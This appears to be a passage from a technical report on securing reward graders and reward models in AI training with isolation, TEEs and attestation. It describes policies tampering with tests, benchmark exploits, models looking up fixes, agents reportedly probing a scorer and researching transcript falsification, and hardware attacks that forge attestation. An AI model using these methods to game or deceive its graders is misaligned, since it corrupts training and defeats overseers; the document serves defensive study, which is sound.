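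The developer can keep the test files, which don't need to change, on a read-only volume, or run the tests in a fresh sandbox that receives only the patch, as in the bug-fixing example. Both measures reduce what the policy can tamper with. But the tests still have to run the patch, and in that example the patch alone was enough to produce a false score.

Attestation can show that the approved test program was in the sandbox, but De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues explain that attestation alone does not guarantee that the attested software ever ran. Their proofs of execution provide that guarantee for a sensor, so they might seem to suit a test program too.

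However, a test program has to call the patched code. If the patched code is outside the monitored memory region, the call resets the flag to 0, and even a legitimate test run can't produce a valid proof. If it is inside the region, the patch can jump straight to the last instruction and the flag stays at 1. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues exclude faults within the program from their guarantee and expect the verifier to look for them beforehand. EXIA similarly requires a verifier who knows every input. In the bug-fixing task, the policy has just written the patch, and the developer runs the tests to find out whether it is faulty.

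The developer's one reliable record of the attempt is the policy's own output. The training system generates that output, so it can hash every command and edit without relying on the sandbox. Everitt and colleagues show that a reward function based on the whole history of actions and observations can avoid reward-input tampering whenever some fixed way of acting reliably completes the task. Their construction rewards the agent only for acting in exactly that way, which they acknowledge is impractical because a designer who knew the right actions could program them directly.

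A more practical version would search the commands and the patch for signs of tampering and give a score of 0 if it found any. It would catch the line that ends the process in attempt 17. A policy could get the same effect in other ways, such as replacing the function that compares results, so the method depends on how well the grader recognises such tricks. Attestation can confirm that the search ran, but not that it was thorough.

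### Corruption before approval

In the cases so far, the reward model itself was sound. But an agent or an intruder can corrupt the feedback used to train it before anyone computes a reference value.

When the agent does this, Everitt and colleagues call it feedback tampering and treat it as a form of reward function tampering. In their first grid, the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks until the agent visits the user's tile, which corrects it. The agent can keep the faulty function by avoiding that tile. They also imagine an agent that receives wireless updates to its reward function from the manufacturer and works out how to send itself an update that always gives the maximum reward.

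Suppose a developer trains a reward model on 100,000 comparisons between pieces of code. An intruder takes over several raters' accounts and reverses the labels on 2,000 comparisons, so the model learns to prefer code that stores passwords unencrypted. The developer tests the model on another 1,000 comparisons from the same raters. About 20 of these probably concern passwords, and the intruder has reversed those labels too, so the model scores well. The developer approves the weights and publishes their hash.

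From then on, every attestation succeeds, because the corrupted weights are the approved weights. Condition A holds and F fails. If an engineer noticed the problem and loaded a corrected reward model, that model would fail the check until somebody approved its hash. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* makes a similar point about models that score grant applications. A model inherits any biases in its training data, however securely the agency attests it. A poorly trained model, in the paper's words, "will produce attestable but poor evaluations".

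The developer could also train the reward model in a TEE and attest to a hash of the feedback. This would show that the weights came from a particular dataset and reveal whether anyone later replaced that dataset. If each rater signed their labels, an investigator could trace the reversed ones to the hijacked accounts. But the reversed labels would be in the attested dataset with valid signatures, so the evidence would not distinguish them from honest ones.

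The risk is greater if the developer keeps updating the reward model during the run using comparisons of the policy's latest outputs, because the policy's behaviour then affects the feedback that shapes its future rewards. If the policy learns to write code that looks secure to a hurried rater, the next reward model may favour that style more strongly. Having the grader record the hash of each new reward model would show when the weights changed, but not whether the feedback behind the change was sound.

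Everitt and colleagues propose remedies that mostly change what the agent tries to achieve. In one, the agent treats feedback as evidence about what the user wants, so it has no reason to falsify the feedback and can ignore a source it knows to be unreliable. But the designer must specify in advance how feedback relates to the user's wishes, and a formula that assumes sincere feedback does not hold for feedback that someone has tampered with.

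Attestation is more useful after someone discovers the corruption. Each signed score record contains a hash of the grader, which includes the reward model. The developer can therefore list every attempt that the corrupted model scored and restart training from the last weights saved before the first of those attempts.

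## What isolating graders and reward models protects

Attestation can't show that a test log is false or that somebody has corrupted the feedback, so the integrity of the reward depends heavily on who can access the grader, its inputs and its outputs. "Isolating the grader" can mean separating it from the policy's sandbox by ordinary means, running it in a TEE, or attesting it. A developer can do any of these without the others, and they help against different adversaries.

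### Separation, TEEs and attestation

Ordinary separation puts the grader in a different process, container, virtual machine or physical machine from the sandbox. These boundaries vary in strength. Two processes under the same user account usually share files, so code in one can edit the other's program. Two containers have separate files but share a kernel, and a kernel bug may let code cross between them. Two virtual machines share only the hypervisor and the hardware, and two physical machines may share only a network. The host's administrators maintain all of these boundaries and can remove them.

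In a TEE, the processor enforces the boundary, so the host can't read or edit the grader's memory. But a TEE protects whatever program the host started in it. If nobody checks the attestation report, an intruder can start an altered grader inside a sound TEE, or run the approved grader outside any TEE, and the training program will accept the scores.

Attestation provides that check but doesn't protect anything by itself. A TPM on an ordinary server can report the correct hash for a grader, and an administrator can still edit that grader in memory an hour later. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) makes a similar distinction for people who send private data to a hosted AI model. Their data may be just as private if they can't verify the software, but they have to trust the model's owner instead of confirming it for themselves.

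| Adversary | Ordinary separation | A TEE adds | Attestation adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A policy in its sandbox | Keeps the policy away from the grader's files and memory | A second barrier if the policy escapes to the grader's host | Evidence if an escaped policy has replaced the grader |
| An insider or intruder who controls the host | Very little, because this adversary administers it | Protection for the running grader's memory | A way for the training program to refuse a substitute |
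| A developer deceiving an auditor | Nothing the auditor can rely on | Nothing, unless the auditor can confirm its use | Evidence that the developer can't forge |

### What separation does against a policy

In the bug-fixing example, the grader runs on a different machine from the sandbox, so the policy cannot affect conditions A and B. This separation requires no special hardware, yet many published evaluations lack even that.

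*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to attack benchmarks. The agent reads a benchmark's code, lists its flaws, and writes an exploit that scores as high as possible without doing the tasks. The exploit must run through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model taking the test.

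BenchJack produced near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks for AI agents without solving a single task. The benchmarks cover software engineering, web browsing, desktop computing and other work. The tenth, AgentBench, has tasks too varied for one exploit to cover, but the exploit still passed every task in one subset.

BenchJack also listed 219 distinct flaws, which Wang and colleagues sort into eight classes. The working exploits confirm only the flaws they use, and some of the others might be harmless on their own. The last column of this table is not from their paper but follows from their descriptions of the classes.

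| Class of flaw | What goes wrong | Effect of ordinary separation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared environment | The policy can alter the place where grading happens. | Closes it |
| Excessive permissions | The sandbox allows access that the task doesn't need, such as control of the host. | Closes it |
| Answers within reach | The policy can find the reference solution. | Narrows it: hides private copies but not public ones |
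| Executing the policy's output | The grader runs text from the policy as code. | Narrows it: limits what that code can reach |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader believes files or logs that the policy could have influenced. | Narrows it: protects the grader's own files only |
| Judge manipulation | An answer contains instructions that sway a model acting as judge. | None |
| Weak matching | An answer passes because the expected words appear somewhere in it. | None |
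| Gaps in scoring logic | The rules give credit without checking the work. | None |

In six of the ten benchmarks, the main flaw was a shared environment, reliance on untrusted output, or both. Shared environments accounted for relatively few of the 219 flaws, but each tended to expose every task in a benchmark at once. Gaps in scoring logic were common but usually had to be exploited one task at a time.

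Separation can narrow some classes but not eliminate them, because the grader must still receive the policy's answer. If the grader runs part of that answer as code, moving the grader to another machine doesn't stop the code from falsifying the score. How many scores the code can falsify depends on what it can reach. It can falsify only one if it runs in a process that handles a single answer and then closes, but it can falsify all of them if it runs in a grader that keeps running and has control of its host.

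Isolation is similarly limited when a grader trusts untrusted output. A separate machine stops the policy from writing a false result into the grader's own files. But in the earlier example of attempt 17, the false log came from the patch itself, which had to run for the tests to mean anything. Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bug-fixing tasks, where the grader accepts test results from a container in which the submitted patch also runs.

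Isolating the grader cannot hide answers from a policy that has a copy of them. For example, the public release of NetArena, a benchmark for managing computer networks, includes all 5,000 answers to one of its tasks along with the code.

The last three classes are faults in the scoring rule, so they violate condition F. Reinforcement learning inherits its verifier's errors (V and Gandhudi, 2026, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*). In MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering, a submission that crashes the scoring code receives no score, and later code doesn't treat the missing score as a failure. The same program would make the same mistake on a separate machine or in a TEE with a valid attestation report.

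V and Gandhudi studied weakened graders on tasks where they could calculate the correct reward exactly. The tasks concern access rules over 124,416 possible situations, and a program can list every minimal set of reasons that justifies each decision. They weakened the grader in seven ways, such as checking only the final answer or using a language model as judge. They trained models against each version and scored the same attempts with the exact grader. An audit of the weakened grader, together with a short trial run, predicted what kind of fault training would produce. One of the seven graders used an outdated copy of the rules, which a measurement could reveal. The other six would pass attestation if the developer had approved them.

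### Repairing the grader and moving it

Wang and colleagues also tested whether code changes could fix the flaws. A second coding agent patched each benchmark against the exploit, and BenchJack then attacked the patched version. One round of patches blocked almost all of the original exploits. But when BenchJack looked for new exploits, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. The patches did worst where the policy and the grader shared an environment. Code that runs in the same environment as the policy can check itself for changes, but the policy can also change the check.

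Three rounds of attack and repair on those four benchmarks (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro) then cut the share of exploitable tasks from near 100% to under 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. These results come from the benchmarks that had already responded best to patching, and zero means only that this attacker found no more exploits.

WebArena's main flaws were that agents could reach the answers and that its answer matching was weak, so code changes can fix some problems that separating the grader can't. Separation seems to fix the problems of a shared environment better than code changes do, although SWE-bench Pro had a shared environment and still improved a lot. A developer therefore has to both separate the grader from the agent and correct its rules.

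Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) got similarly uneven results with a different system in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*. One model attacks the grader, another repairs it, and a solver checks that honest solutions still pass. They tested the repaired graders by asking a stronger model to carry out exploits others had published. On KernelBench, which tests whether a model can write fast GPU code, the exploits' success rate fell from 62% to 0%. On Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it fell only from 50% to 39%. Terminal Bench was also one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues could not repair with a single round of patches.

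Their solver matters because a repair can make a grader too strict. On KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues saved time by checking the repairs against one reference solution instead of a range of honest attempts. The repairs then blocked a legitimate programming function that the reference solution didn't use. In training, honest attempts that used it would score zero.

Wang and colleagues condense their findings into a checklist of 30 questions. Its recommendations include running the grader outside the agent's container, copying the agent's work out before examining it, and checking, before running the scoring scripts, that nobody has changed them. That last check is a small local version of measurement. Another recommendation is to submit empty answers to every task and investigate any score above zero, which can reveal certain scoring gaps without any security technology.

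### Keeping the answers away from the policy

A developer can also prevent the policy from accessing the answers. Li and colleagues say that adding the tests only after the agent has finished removes the main channel for reward hacking on their terminal tasks.

Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool, changed the model's environment instead. Its report, Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, compares scores under two set-ups on two benchmarks built from bugs that programmers had already fixed. In the usual set-up, a model could search the web or the project's saved history for the real fix. The stricter set-up removed the history until scoring time and blocked network access, except to a list of sites that supply software packages.

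| Model | Points lost on SWE-bench Pro | Points lost on SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | 20.7 | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 14.1 | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Under 1 | Under 1 |

On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. These are a vendor's figures. Some of the drop may also come from losing honest work that needed the web, and Jain notes that how often models cheat depends on the prompt.

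An automated audit concluded that Opus 4.8 Max had looked up the fix in 63% of its successful attempts on SWE-bench Pro. Those attempts accounted for about 55 of its 87.1 points, but its score fell by only 14.1 points when it could no longer look up fixes, so it could apparently have solved many of those bugs anyway. A reward based on passing tests would have given the same credit for looking up a fix as for working it out.

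None of this involved tampering with the grader. The model copied a correct fix, the tests really passed, and the log was accurate, so the problem lies in F. Attesting the grader would not have changed the scores in either set-up.

### When the host is hostile

Suppose the grader starts on Monday and an intruder takes over its host on Wednesday. On an ordinary server, the intruder can set *t* to 1 in memory. In a TEE, the intruder would have to stop the grader and start a different program, and a training program that checks attestation reports would reject the new program's scores. This protection requires both the TEE, which keeps the intruder from changing the grader's memory, and attestation, which lets the training program detect the replacement.

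A policy that escapes from its sandbox can become this kind of adversary. If the sandbox and the grader are two virtual machines on the same server, a flaw in the hypervisor could give the policy control of both. If the grader runs in a TEE, the policy could still stop it or feed it false inputs, but could not edit the grader's memory without also breaking the TEE. Some attackers can break a TEE, especially with physical access to the machine.

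Moving the grader to another physical server also adds a second barrier against the policy, and usually costs less than a TEE. I think it is the better place to start for a developer worried only about the policy. The case for a TEE is stronger if the developer rents the grading machines from someone else, or if many employees have administrator access to them.

### When someone else must be convinced

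Isolating the grader and running it in a TEE can protect a score without giving an outsider any evidence that the score was protected. Attestation is necessary when the person relying on the score has reason to doubt the person who runs the machine.

In *VRMaaS*, Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) describe a marketplace where workers submit answers from language models, a company scores them with a reward model, and a payment service pays according to the scores. The company could save money by switching to a cheaper reward model, and the score wouldn't reveal the switch. Their prototype attaches a cryptographic proof to each score, so it doesn't need a TEE. They don't claim that the reward model is well trained or unbiased.

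An honest developer can also use attestation to detect silent changes. Suppose an update fails on one of a developer's 40 grading machines, so that machine scores about 2.5% of all attempts with last month's reward model. The scores would still look reasonable, so the developer might not notice, but the machine's measurement would differ from those of the other 39. An ordinary inventory program could find the same fault if the developer trusts the machines to report their software accurately.

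A brief search of research preprints found no AI laboratory that attests its reward pipeline. The search did not cover laboratories' own websites or the news, so one may exist. The paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs is about running finished models for users. It mentions training as another possible use of the technology but leaves it out of scope.

### Whether isolation keeps up with capability

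Everitt and colleagues expect that isolating or encrypting the reward process will not "scale indefinitely with agent capabilities", because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. These defences don't remove the agent's incentive to tamper if tampering would raise its reward, and the agent gets better at tampering as its abilities improve.

They would rather remove the incentive. An ordinary agent that plans at time *k* adds up the rewards it expects from the reward function as it will be at each later time:

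R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + …

The agent can increase this total by changing a later Θ, the parameters of the reward function. In an alternative that Everitt and colleagues trace to Schmidhuber, the agent evaluates every future state with the reward function it has now:

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + …

Changing a later Θ no longer raises the total directly. But Θ may still matter to the agent's plan because it determines how the agent will act later. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to protect its current reward function, even if the function is faulty. In the grid with rocks and diamonds, it avoids the tile that would correct the function and collects rocks. An agent that plans as if its reward function would never change has no reason to seek or avoid the correction. Its optimal plan takes it over the tile, and it then collects diamonds as the designer intended.

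The second result depends on assumptions, including that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. Everitt and colleagues also say that practical algorithms still need to be developed. Isolation is still necessary with these designs because, in the bug-fixing example, the training program reinforces whatever behaviour receives a high score, regardless of how the policy plans.

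Isolation can keep tampering out of a training run because the run has a limited number of attempts. Suppose a run includes a million. If one attempt in 1,000 corrupts the grader, the policy gets about 1,000 rewarded examples of tampering to learn from. If isolation cuts the rate to one in 10 million, there is only about a 10% chance that the run includes even one. A more capable policy would corrupt the grader more often, so the same isolation might not be enough next year, but it can still protect this year's run.

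The evidence on how long defences last is mixed. Zhong and colleagues built theirs with Gemini 3 Flash and tested them against stronger models that could not see the grader's code. On KernelBench, the attack success rate fell from 76% to 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 61% to 0% for Claude Opus 4.7. On Terminal Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell only from 39% to 17%, so many attacks still got past the defences built with the weaker model. Cursor's comparison supports Everitt and colleagues' concern. Removing the saved history and restricting web access made almost no difference to Opus 4.6's scores but lowered Opus 4.8 Max's score on one benchmark by 14 points, although the gaps for GPT models were generally smaller.

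Separation also makes tampering attempts easier to notice. If the policy and the grader share a container, tampering may look like any other file edit. If the grader is on another machine, the policy has to try to connect to it, which it has no reason to do when fixing a bug. The network can block and log the attempt.

About 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a security test in July 2026. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, an outside evaluator, they apparently did so more to learn how the test's scorer worked than to steal the test's answers. They also researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers.

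A developer who relies on logs to expose tampering therefore has to keep them where the policy can't write to them. Someone also has to read the logs and fix the weakness that allowed the tampering. If the developer only lowers the score of any tampering attempt that appears in the log, training may favour attempts that the log doesn't record.

Everitt and colleagues' doubt concerns arbitrarily capable agents, so it is compatible with the case for isolation in a particular run. In practice, developers need to find weaknesses faster than their policies do. They have one advantage, because they can read the grader's code and the policy usually can't.

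### Secrecy, debugging and outside scrutiny

A TEE can keep a reward model's weights secret from the host, which protects them from theft. This secrecy can also help keep a policy from studying the weights to find answers that the reward model overrates. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner of a model with dangerous capabilities may want to block even its own direct access to the weights. Doing this for a grader would protect it against insiders but also make it harder for the developer's staff to examine.

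Keeping a grader's code secret can hide its flaws from the reviewers who would correct them, without reliably hiding them from the policy. On one KernelBench task, Zhong and colleagues' attackers exploited a flaw in the speed calculation twice when they could read the grader's code. None of 49 attempts without the code found it. That result is still consistent with a true success rate as high as about 6%. Even at a rate of one in 10,000, a training run with a million attempts would find the flaw about 100 times.

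The difference also shows up across whole benchmarks. Zhong and colleagues asked three leading models to look for shortcuts in 1,968 tasks from five sources, given only the task descriptions. They found ways to cheat on 323 (16%), including 13 of the 89 tasks in Terminal Bench 2.0. BenchJack read the code and got a near-perfect score on Terminal-Bench, which Wang and colleagues also list with 89 tasks. The two studies used different attackers and rules, so the gap isn't all due to secrecy. Still, a developer who tests a grader without reading its code may badly underestimate its flaws.

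A developer could keep the test answers and the reward model's weights secret while letting outsiders read the scoring code. An auditor needs that code to know what the grader's hash represents. The developer could also let outside testers submit examples to the reward model and see the scores, although enough queries might help someone imitate the model or learn its weaknesses.

TEEs also make debugging harder. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, TEEs disable breakpoints, traces and performance counters because an attacker could use the same tools to watch or alter the program. If the grader gives a correct patch a score of 0, an engineer can't pause the grader and look at its variables. Restarting the grader with debugging on would open its memory to the host, and a careful verifier would then reject its scores.

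The engineer can run an unprotected copy on the recorded input instead. That works for a scorer like the one that misread Greek numbers, which makes the same mistake every time. It may not work if the fault depends on timing or if a judge samples its answers at random. More detailed logs would help, but they could reveal secret test answers. Adding a log message to the code also changes the grader's measurement, so a cautious auditor may want to read the new code before accepting it.

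## The trust that remains in hardware, builds and people

An attested grader can pass every check described so far and still mislead an auditor. The signature on its report is good evidence only if nobody else can use the key. The grader is isolated only if the chip works as its maker describes, and an approved hash can be trusted only as far as the people who approved it.

| Assumption | What may be false about the score if the assumption fails |
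|---|---|
| The chip maker's keys, and the keys inside its chips, stay secret. | The approved grader may never have run. Anyone with a stolen key can sign a report for a program that returns 0.92 every time. |
| The chip and its firmware isolate the TEE as specified. | The approved grader may have started, but the host could have changed *t* or the reward model's weights afterwards. |
| Nobody tampers with the machine physically. | The approved grader may never have run, or may have run with altered memory, because physical access can expose keys and defeat isolation. |
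| The program matches the source code that people reviewed. | The program with the approved hash produced the score, but by a rule that no reviewer saw. |
| The people who set the reference values and the verifier's rules are honest and competent. | The verifier may have accepted the wrong grader, or a machine with a published flaw. |

A score can still be correct when an assumption fails. For example, a developer whose chip has leaked its key may still have run the approved grader on every attempt, but the attestation report is no longer a reason to believe that they did.

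Some failures affect far more scores than others. An attacker who steals the key from one chip can sign reports about computations anywhere. A design flaw affects every machine with that design, while a mistake in one auditor's reference values misleads only the people who rely on that auditor.

The first assumption includes trust in the chip maker. Intel or AMD could certify a key that is not in any chip, by choice or under a government order. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, a summary of the relay attacks on attested TLS, notes that trust in the manufacturer remains an issue even as a standards group works on the protocol.

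### Builds and the people who approve them

A reproducible build lets an auditor confirm that the reviewed source code produces the deployed file. Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* explains why this is not quite enough. A compiler translates source code into the file that a processor runs. Thompson described one with two hidden alterations. When it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password. When it compiles a new version of the compiler, it adds both alterations to that version, even if the source code contains neither.

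Once such a compiler exists, its author can delete the alterations from the source code. Anyone who reads the source will then find nothing wrong, but compiling it with the existing compiler will produce another altered compiler.

The bug-fixing grader could have this problem even if its scoring script is in Python, because the Python interpreter is itself compiled. A corrupt compiler could recognise the interpreter's source and add a rule that makes every test comparison succeed if the patch contains a certain comment. An auditor who reads the script and the interpreter's source, then builds everything with the same compiler, will get the developer's hash, but the match shows only that they used the same compiler.

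David A. Wheeler developed a defence called diverse double-compiling. The auditor compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler. The result should behave like the suspect compiler, although the file will differ because compilers translate code differently. The auditor then uses this result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler is unaltered and its build is reproducible, the second result matches the suspect compiler bit for bit. The method assumes that the unrelated compiler doesn't contain the same alteration, which is much easier to accept than the assumption that one particular compiler is unaltered.

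A dishonest developer has simpler options than corrupting a compiler, such as changing a configuration file that nobody measures. Thompson's argument about compilers matters mainly because it shows a limit on what reading source code can prove. He pointed out that the same trick works at lower levels, down to the processor's microcode, where it is harder to detect.

Even if the compiler has not been compromised, the auditor depends on whoever maintains the list of approved hashes. An employee can make the verifier accept any grader by adding one line to that list, and all the signatures will still be valid. Requiring people from two organisations to sign each change would make this harder. Somebody could also compromise the computer that runs the verifier. Attesting that computer would require another verifier, so the relying party eventually has to trust a person or organisation.

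### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

Researchers broke several of these assumptions on current server hardware between October 2025 and September 2026. All the attacks below require at least administrator control of the machine.

The attack in *TEE.fail*, which Chuang, Seto and colleagues disclosed in October 2025, also requires physical access. They built the equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. They obtained an attestation key from an Intel machine with every security update installed, which let them sign SGX or TDX reports for software that was not in a TEE. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a forged report that received Intel's best status, "UpToDate", even though its measurements were nonsensical.

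A developer with such a key could compute scores on a laptop and attach reports that contain the approved grader's hashes. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest server chips. A grader signs its score records with the same kind of key, so anyone who stole it could sign a score of 0.92 for any attempt.

The attack also undermines GPU attestation, because the software in the confidential virtual machine checks the GPU's report, and a forged TDX report can misrepresent that software. Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and passed the check while their workload ran without protection. A developer could use the same weakness to run an altered reward model on an ordinary GPU and show the auditor an attestation from a protected one.

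Neither Intel nor AMD offered a fix. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel maintains its earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that no microcode update could fix the memory encryption in its current processors.

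*StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) describes a software attack that lets the host interfere with a running program inside an SEV-SNP virtual machine. The attack, which became public in January 2026, needs no physical access. CISPA, the German institute where the researchers work, lists demonstrations against a remote login program, a program that grants administrator rights, and cryptographic keys. StackWarp breaks the assumption of isolation and therefore condition B. The attacker does not need to forge a report, because the genuine one still correctly describes how the machine started.

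CISPA says the vulnerability affects AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists the first two generations of EPYC server chips as unaffected, probably because SEV-SNP arrived only with the third. AMD released microcode patches in July 2025, six months before the disclosure. AMD rates the severity at 4.6 out of 10. The scoring system lowers the score when an attack requires administrator rights, but if an auditor suspects the machine's owner, they have to assume the attacker already has those rights.

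*FABRICKED*, by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) of ETH Zurich, describes an attack that did forge reports. The attacker controls the hypervisor and the motherboard's start-up firmware but never touches the machine. AMD's threat model treats both the hypervisor and this firmware as untrusted, so SEV-SNP should prevent the attack. The researchers also ran a protected virtual machine in debug mode without any SEV-SNP mechanism detecting it. An auditor who checked the debug bit, as described earlier, could therefore have received a false answer.

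AMD patched its server processors between 26 November and 15 December 2025 and published *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) in April. Schlüter and colleagues also wanted to study Intel's equivalent protections but found this infeasible because Intel's checks are proprietary and undocumented. The lack of a similar finding for Intel is therefore weak evidence that its design is sounder.

The DDRop attack, from September 2026, requires a brief visit to the machine to install a small device. The attacker does everything else through software, with control of the hypervisor and firmware. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, put the cost of the parts at $159. The attack works because these TEEs encrypt memory without checking that its contents are current. On Intel machines, the researchers gave their own virtual machine the launch measurement of a trusted one, and the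 platform signed that measurement.

A false launch measurement makes the other measurements unreliable too. An auditor trusts the run-time registers only because the launch measurement identifies trustworthy firmware. If an attacker forges that measurement, the attacker's own firmware can extend the registers with the approved hashes for the kernel and the grader.

De Meulemeester and colleagues could also switch a victim's trust domain into debug mode without changing its attestation status, but only in TDX's default memory mode. An optional stronger mode prevents this switch but not the forged launch measurement. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on AMD's SEV-SNP is more limited, that Intel and AMD both consider the attack outside their threat models, and that no simple software patch is possible.

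### Whether the machine's operator counts as an attacker

The chip makers had already stated these limits. Intel points to a 2021 publication on its server memory encryption, which offers "no integrity or anti-replay protection" against attackers with physical access. Intel also advises relying parties to understand how well the platforms they trust are physically protected. AMD's technical paper on SEV-SNP treats physical attacks as out of scope.

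De Meulemeester and colleagues answer that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider, whose staff can open the servers. They also list technicians who can reach the racks, tampering during delivery, and legal orders as ways to get the brief physical access that DDRop needs. Chuang and colleagues write that chip makers design server TEEs for data centres and rely on the operator for physical security, but many applications use TEEs so that nobody has to trust the operator.

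Intel and AMD are right about what they promised, and they had an engineering reason for limiting it. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel's older design for personal computers protected memory more strongly but covered only 512 MB, while the server design covers up to 1 TB. A small scoring program might fit in 512 MB, but a 140 GB reward model would not.

The researchers are right about how people use TEEs. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes a TEE as separating three roles: running the chip, securing it, and controlling the data. If whoever runs the chip can open the server and forge a report, the auditor has to trust the operator again. These TEEs still protect against the operator's software and remote administrators, which are much of what a cloud customer fears. A large cloud provider can also give access to the racks and control of the hypervisor to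 different people, so that no single employee could carry out the DDRop attack.

A company's threat model determines which flaws it promises to fix, but it can fix others too. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that needs physical access and falls outside the company's threat model, but lists updates for it anyway. TEE.fail and DDRop are harder to address because the weakness is in the memory encryption hardware.

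### What each adversary can reach

Physical access matters more than technical skill for deciding which of the three adversaries could use these attacks.

| Attack | Developer who owns the machines | Intruder who controls the host | Policy in its sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Yes, even on a patched machine | Only with help on site | No |
| StackWarp | On an unpatched machine | On an unpatched machine | Only after escaping to an unpatched host |
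| Fabricked | On an unpatched machine | On an unpatched machine, if the intruder can also replace its firmware | Only after escaping and replacing the firmware |
| DDRop | Yes, even on a patched machine | Only with help on site | No |

A developer who wants to deceive an auditor is in the strongest position, because the developer employs the technicians, controls the software, and can take as long as necessary. A company that trains large models can also easily afford either $159 or $1,000. The developer can therefore forge the attestation evidence unless somebody else guards the machines.

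Attestation still makes deception harder. A developer who wants to hide the use of a different reward model would otherwise only have to edit some log files. With attestation in place, the developer needs specialised hardware and employees willing to install it, any of whom could later tell the auditor. The developer might also be able to pass off an edited log as a mistake, but a device hidden in a server would be difficult to explain.

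A developer that rents its machines from a cloud provider doesn't have this physical access, so forging a report would require the provider's cooperation or a flaw that software can exploit. The auditor should then ask how independent the provider is, because a provider that has invested in the developer may want to protect the developer's reputation.

The policy is the weakest of the possible adversaries. It can run code in its sandbox, but even StackWarp requires administrator control of the host. A policy that escaped the sandbox still couldn't use StackWarp or Fabricked on a patched machine, and it would need a person to install hardware for TEE.fail or DDRop. So the chip makers' exclusion of physical attacks matters very little to a developer if the policy is the only adversary.

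An intruder who breaks in over a network can gain control of the hypervisor, and sometimes of the firmware, but not access to the server room. Bribing a technician can add that physical access. The device used in DDRop can be installed months before the attack, so an intruder who has never been near the building could use one that somebody else installed.

### Patches and version checks

A patch protects an auditor only if the verifier refuses machines that lack it. The minimum SEV-SNP firmware versions AMD published after Fabricked are 28 (1C in hexadecimal) for EPYC 9004 machines and 5 for EPYC 9005 machines. An attacker can't easily fake the version number, because the chip's signing key depends on it.

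AMD's summary of Fabricked mentions "some Zen 5-based products", but its table of fixes also includes three older server series. An auditor who based the acceptance rule on the summary alone would still accept unpatched machines from those series.

Version checks also work only if somebody has found the flaw and told the auditor. Schlüter and colleagues reported Fabricked to AMD in August 2025, and AMD published its advisory the following April. During those eight months, an auditor who followed public advisories probably had no reason to reject an unpatched machine. If the score records include the platform version, the auditor can later list every score from a vulnerable machine, but can't tell from that list whether anyone used the flaw.

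Fixing one flaw doesn't rule out related ones. A May 2026 bulletin (AMD, 2026) describes further flaws that an administrator could use against SEV-SNP, one with a severity of 8.5. *Mior* (2026), published later by the same research project as Fabricked, describes another software-only attack on the same part of the chip, which again lets a malicious host forge valid reports. Khandelwal reports in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* that the attack requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS.

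A strict verifier can also reject machines that nobody has tampered with. AMD sends its firmware to server manufacturers, who have to prepare their own updates, so an operator may be unable to install a fix on the day AMD releases it. If the verifier accepted only the newest version, a training run might stop for weeks, but accepting older versions would mean relying on nobody exploiting the flaw in the meantime.

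### Revocation, seals and inspection

The manufacturer can revoke the certificate of a stolen attestation key only after someone discovers the theft. A thief who sells the key will probably attract attention, but a developer who uses it only to sign reports about its own grader may not. A version check won't reveal the theft either, because the key came from a fully updated machine.

Chuang and colleagues describe two defences that some blockchain projects have begun to adopt. One verifies that a machine is in a secure cloud facility. The other accepts only processors on a list of those known to be in safe places. Without such a list, a forger could use a key from any vulnerable Intel server in the world to attest to a false score. If an auditor lists the processors in a developer's 40 grading machines, the forger needs a key from one of those 40.

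Intel suggests that owners identify their machines by the platform certificates they hold. For an auditor who distrusts the owner, this confirms only that the owner has access to the machine. The method is more useful if an independent cloud provider holds the certificates, because the auditor then knows whose physical security to ask about.

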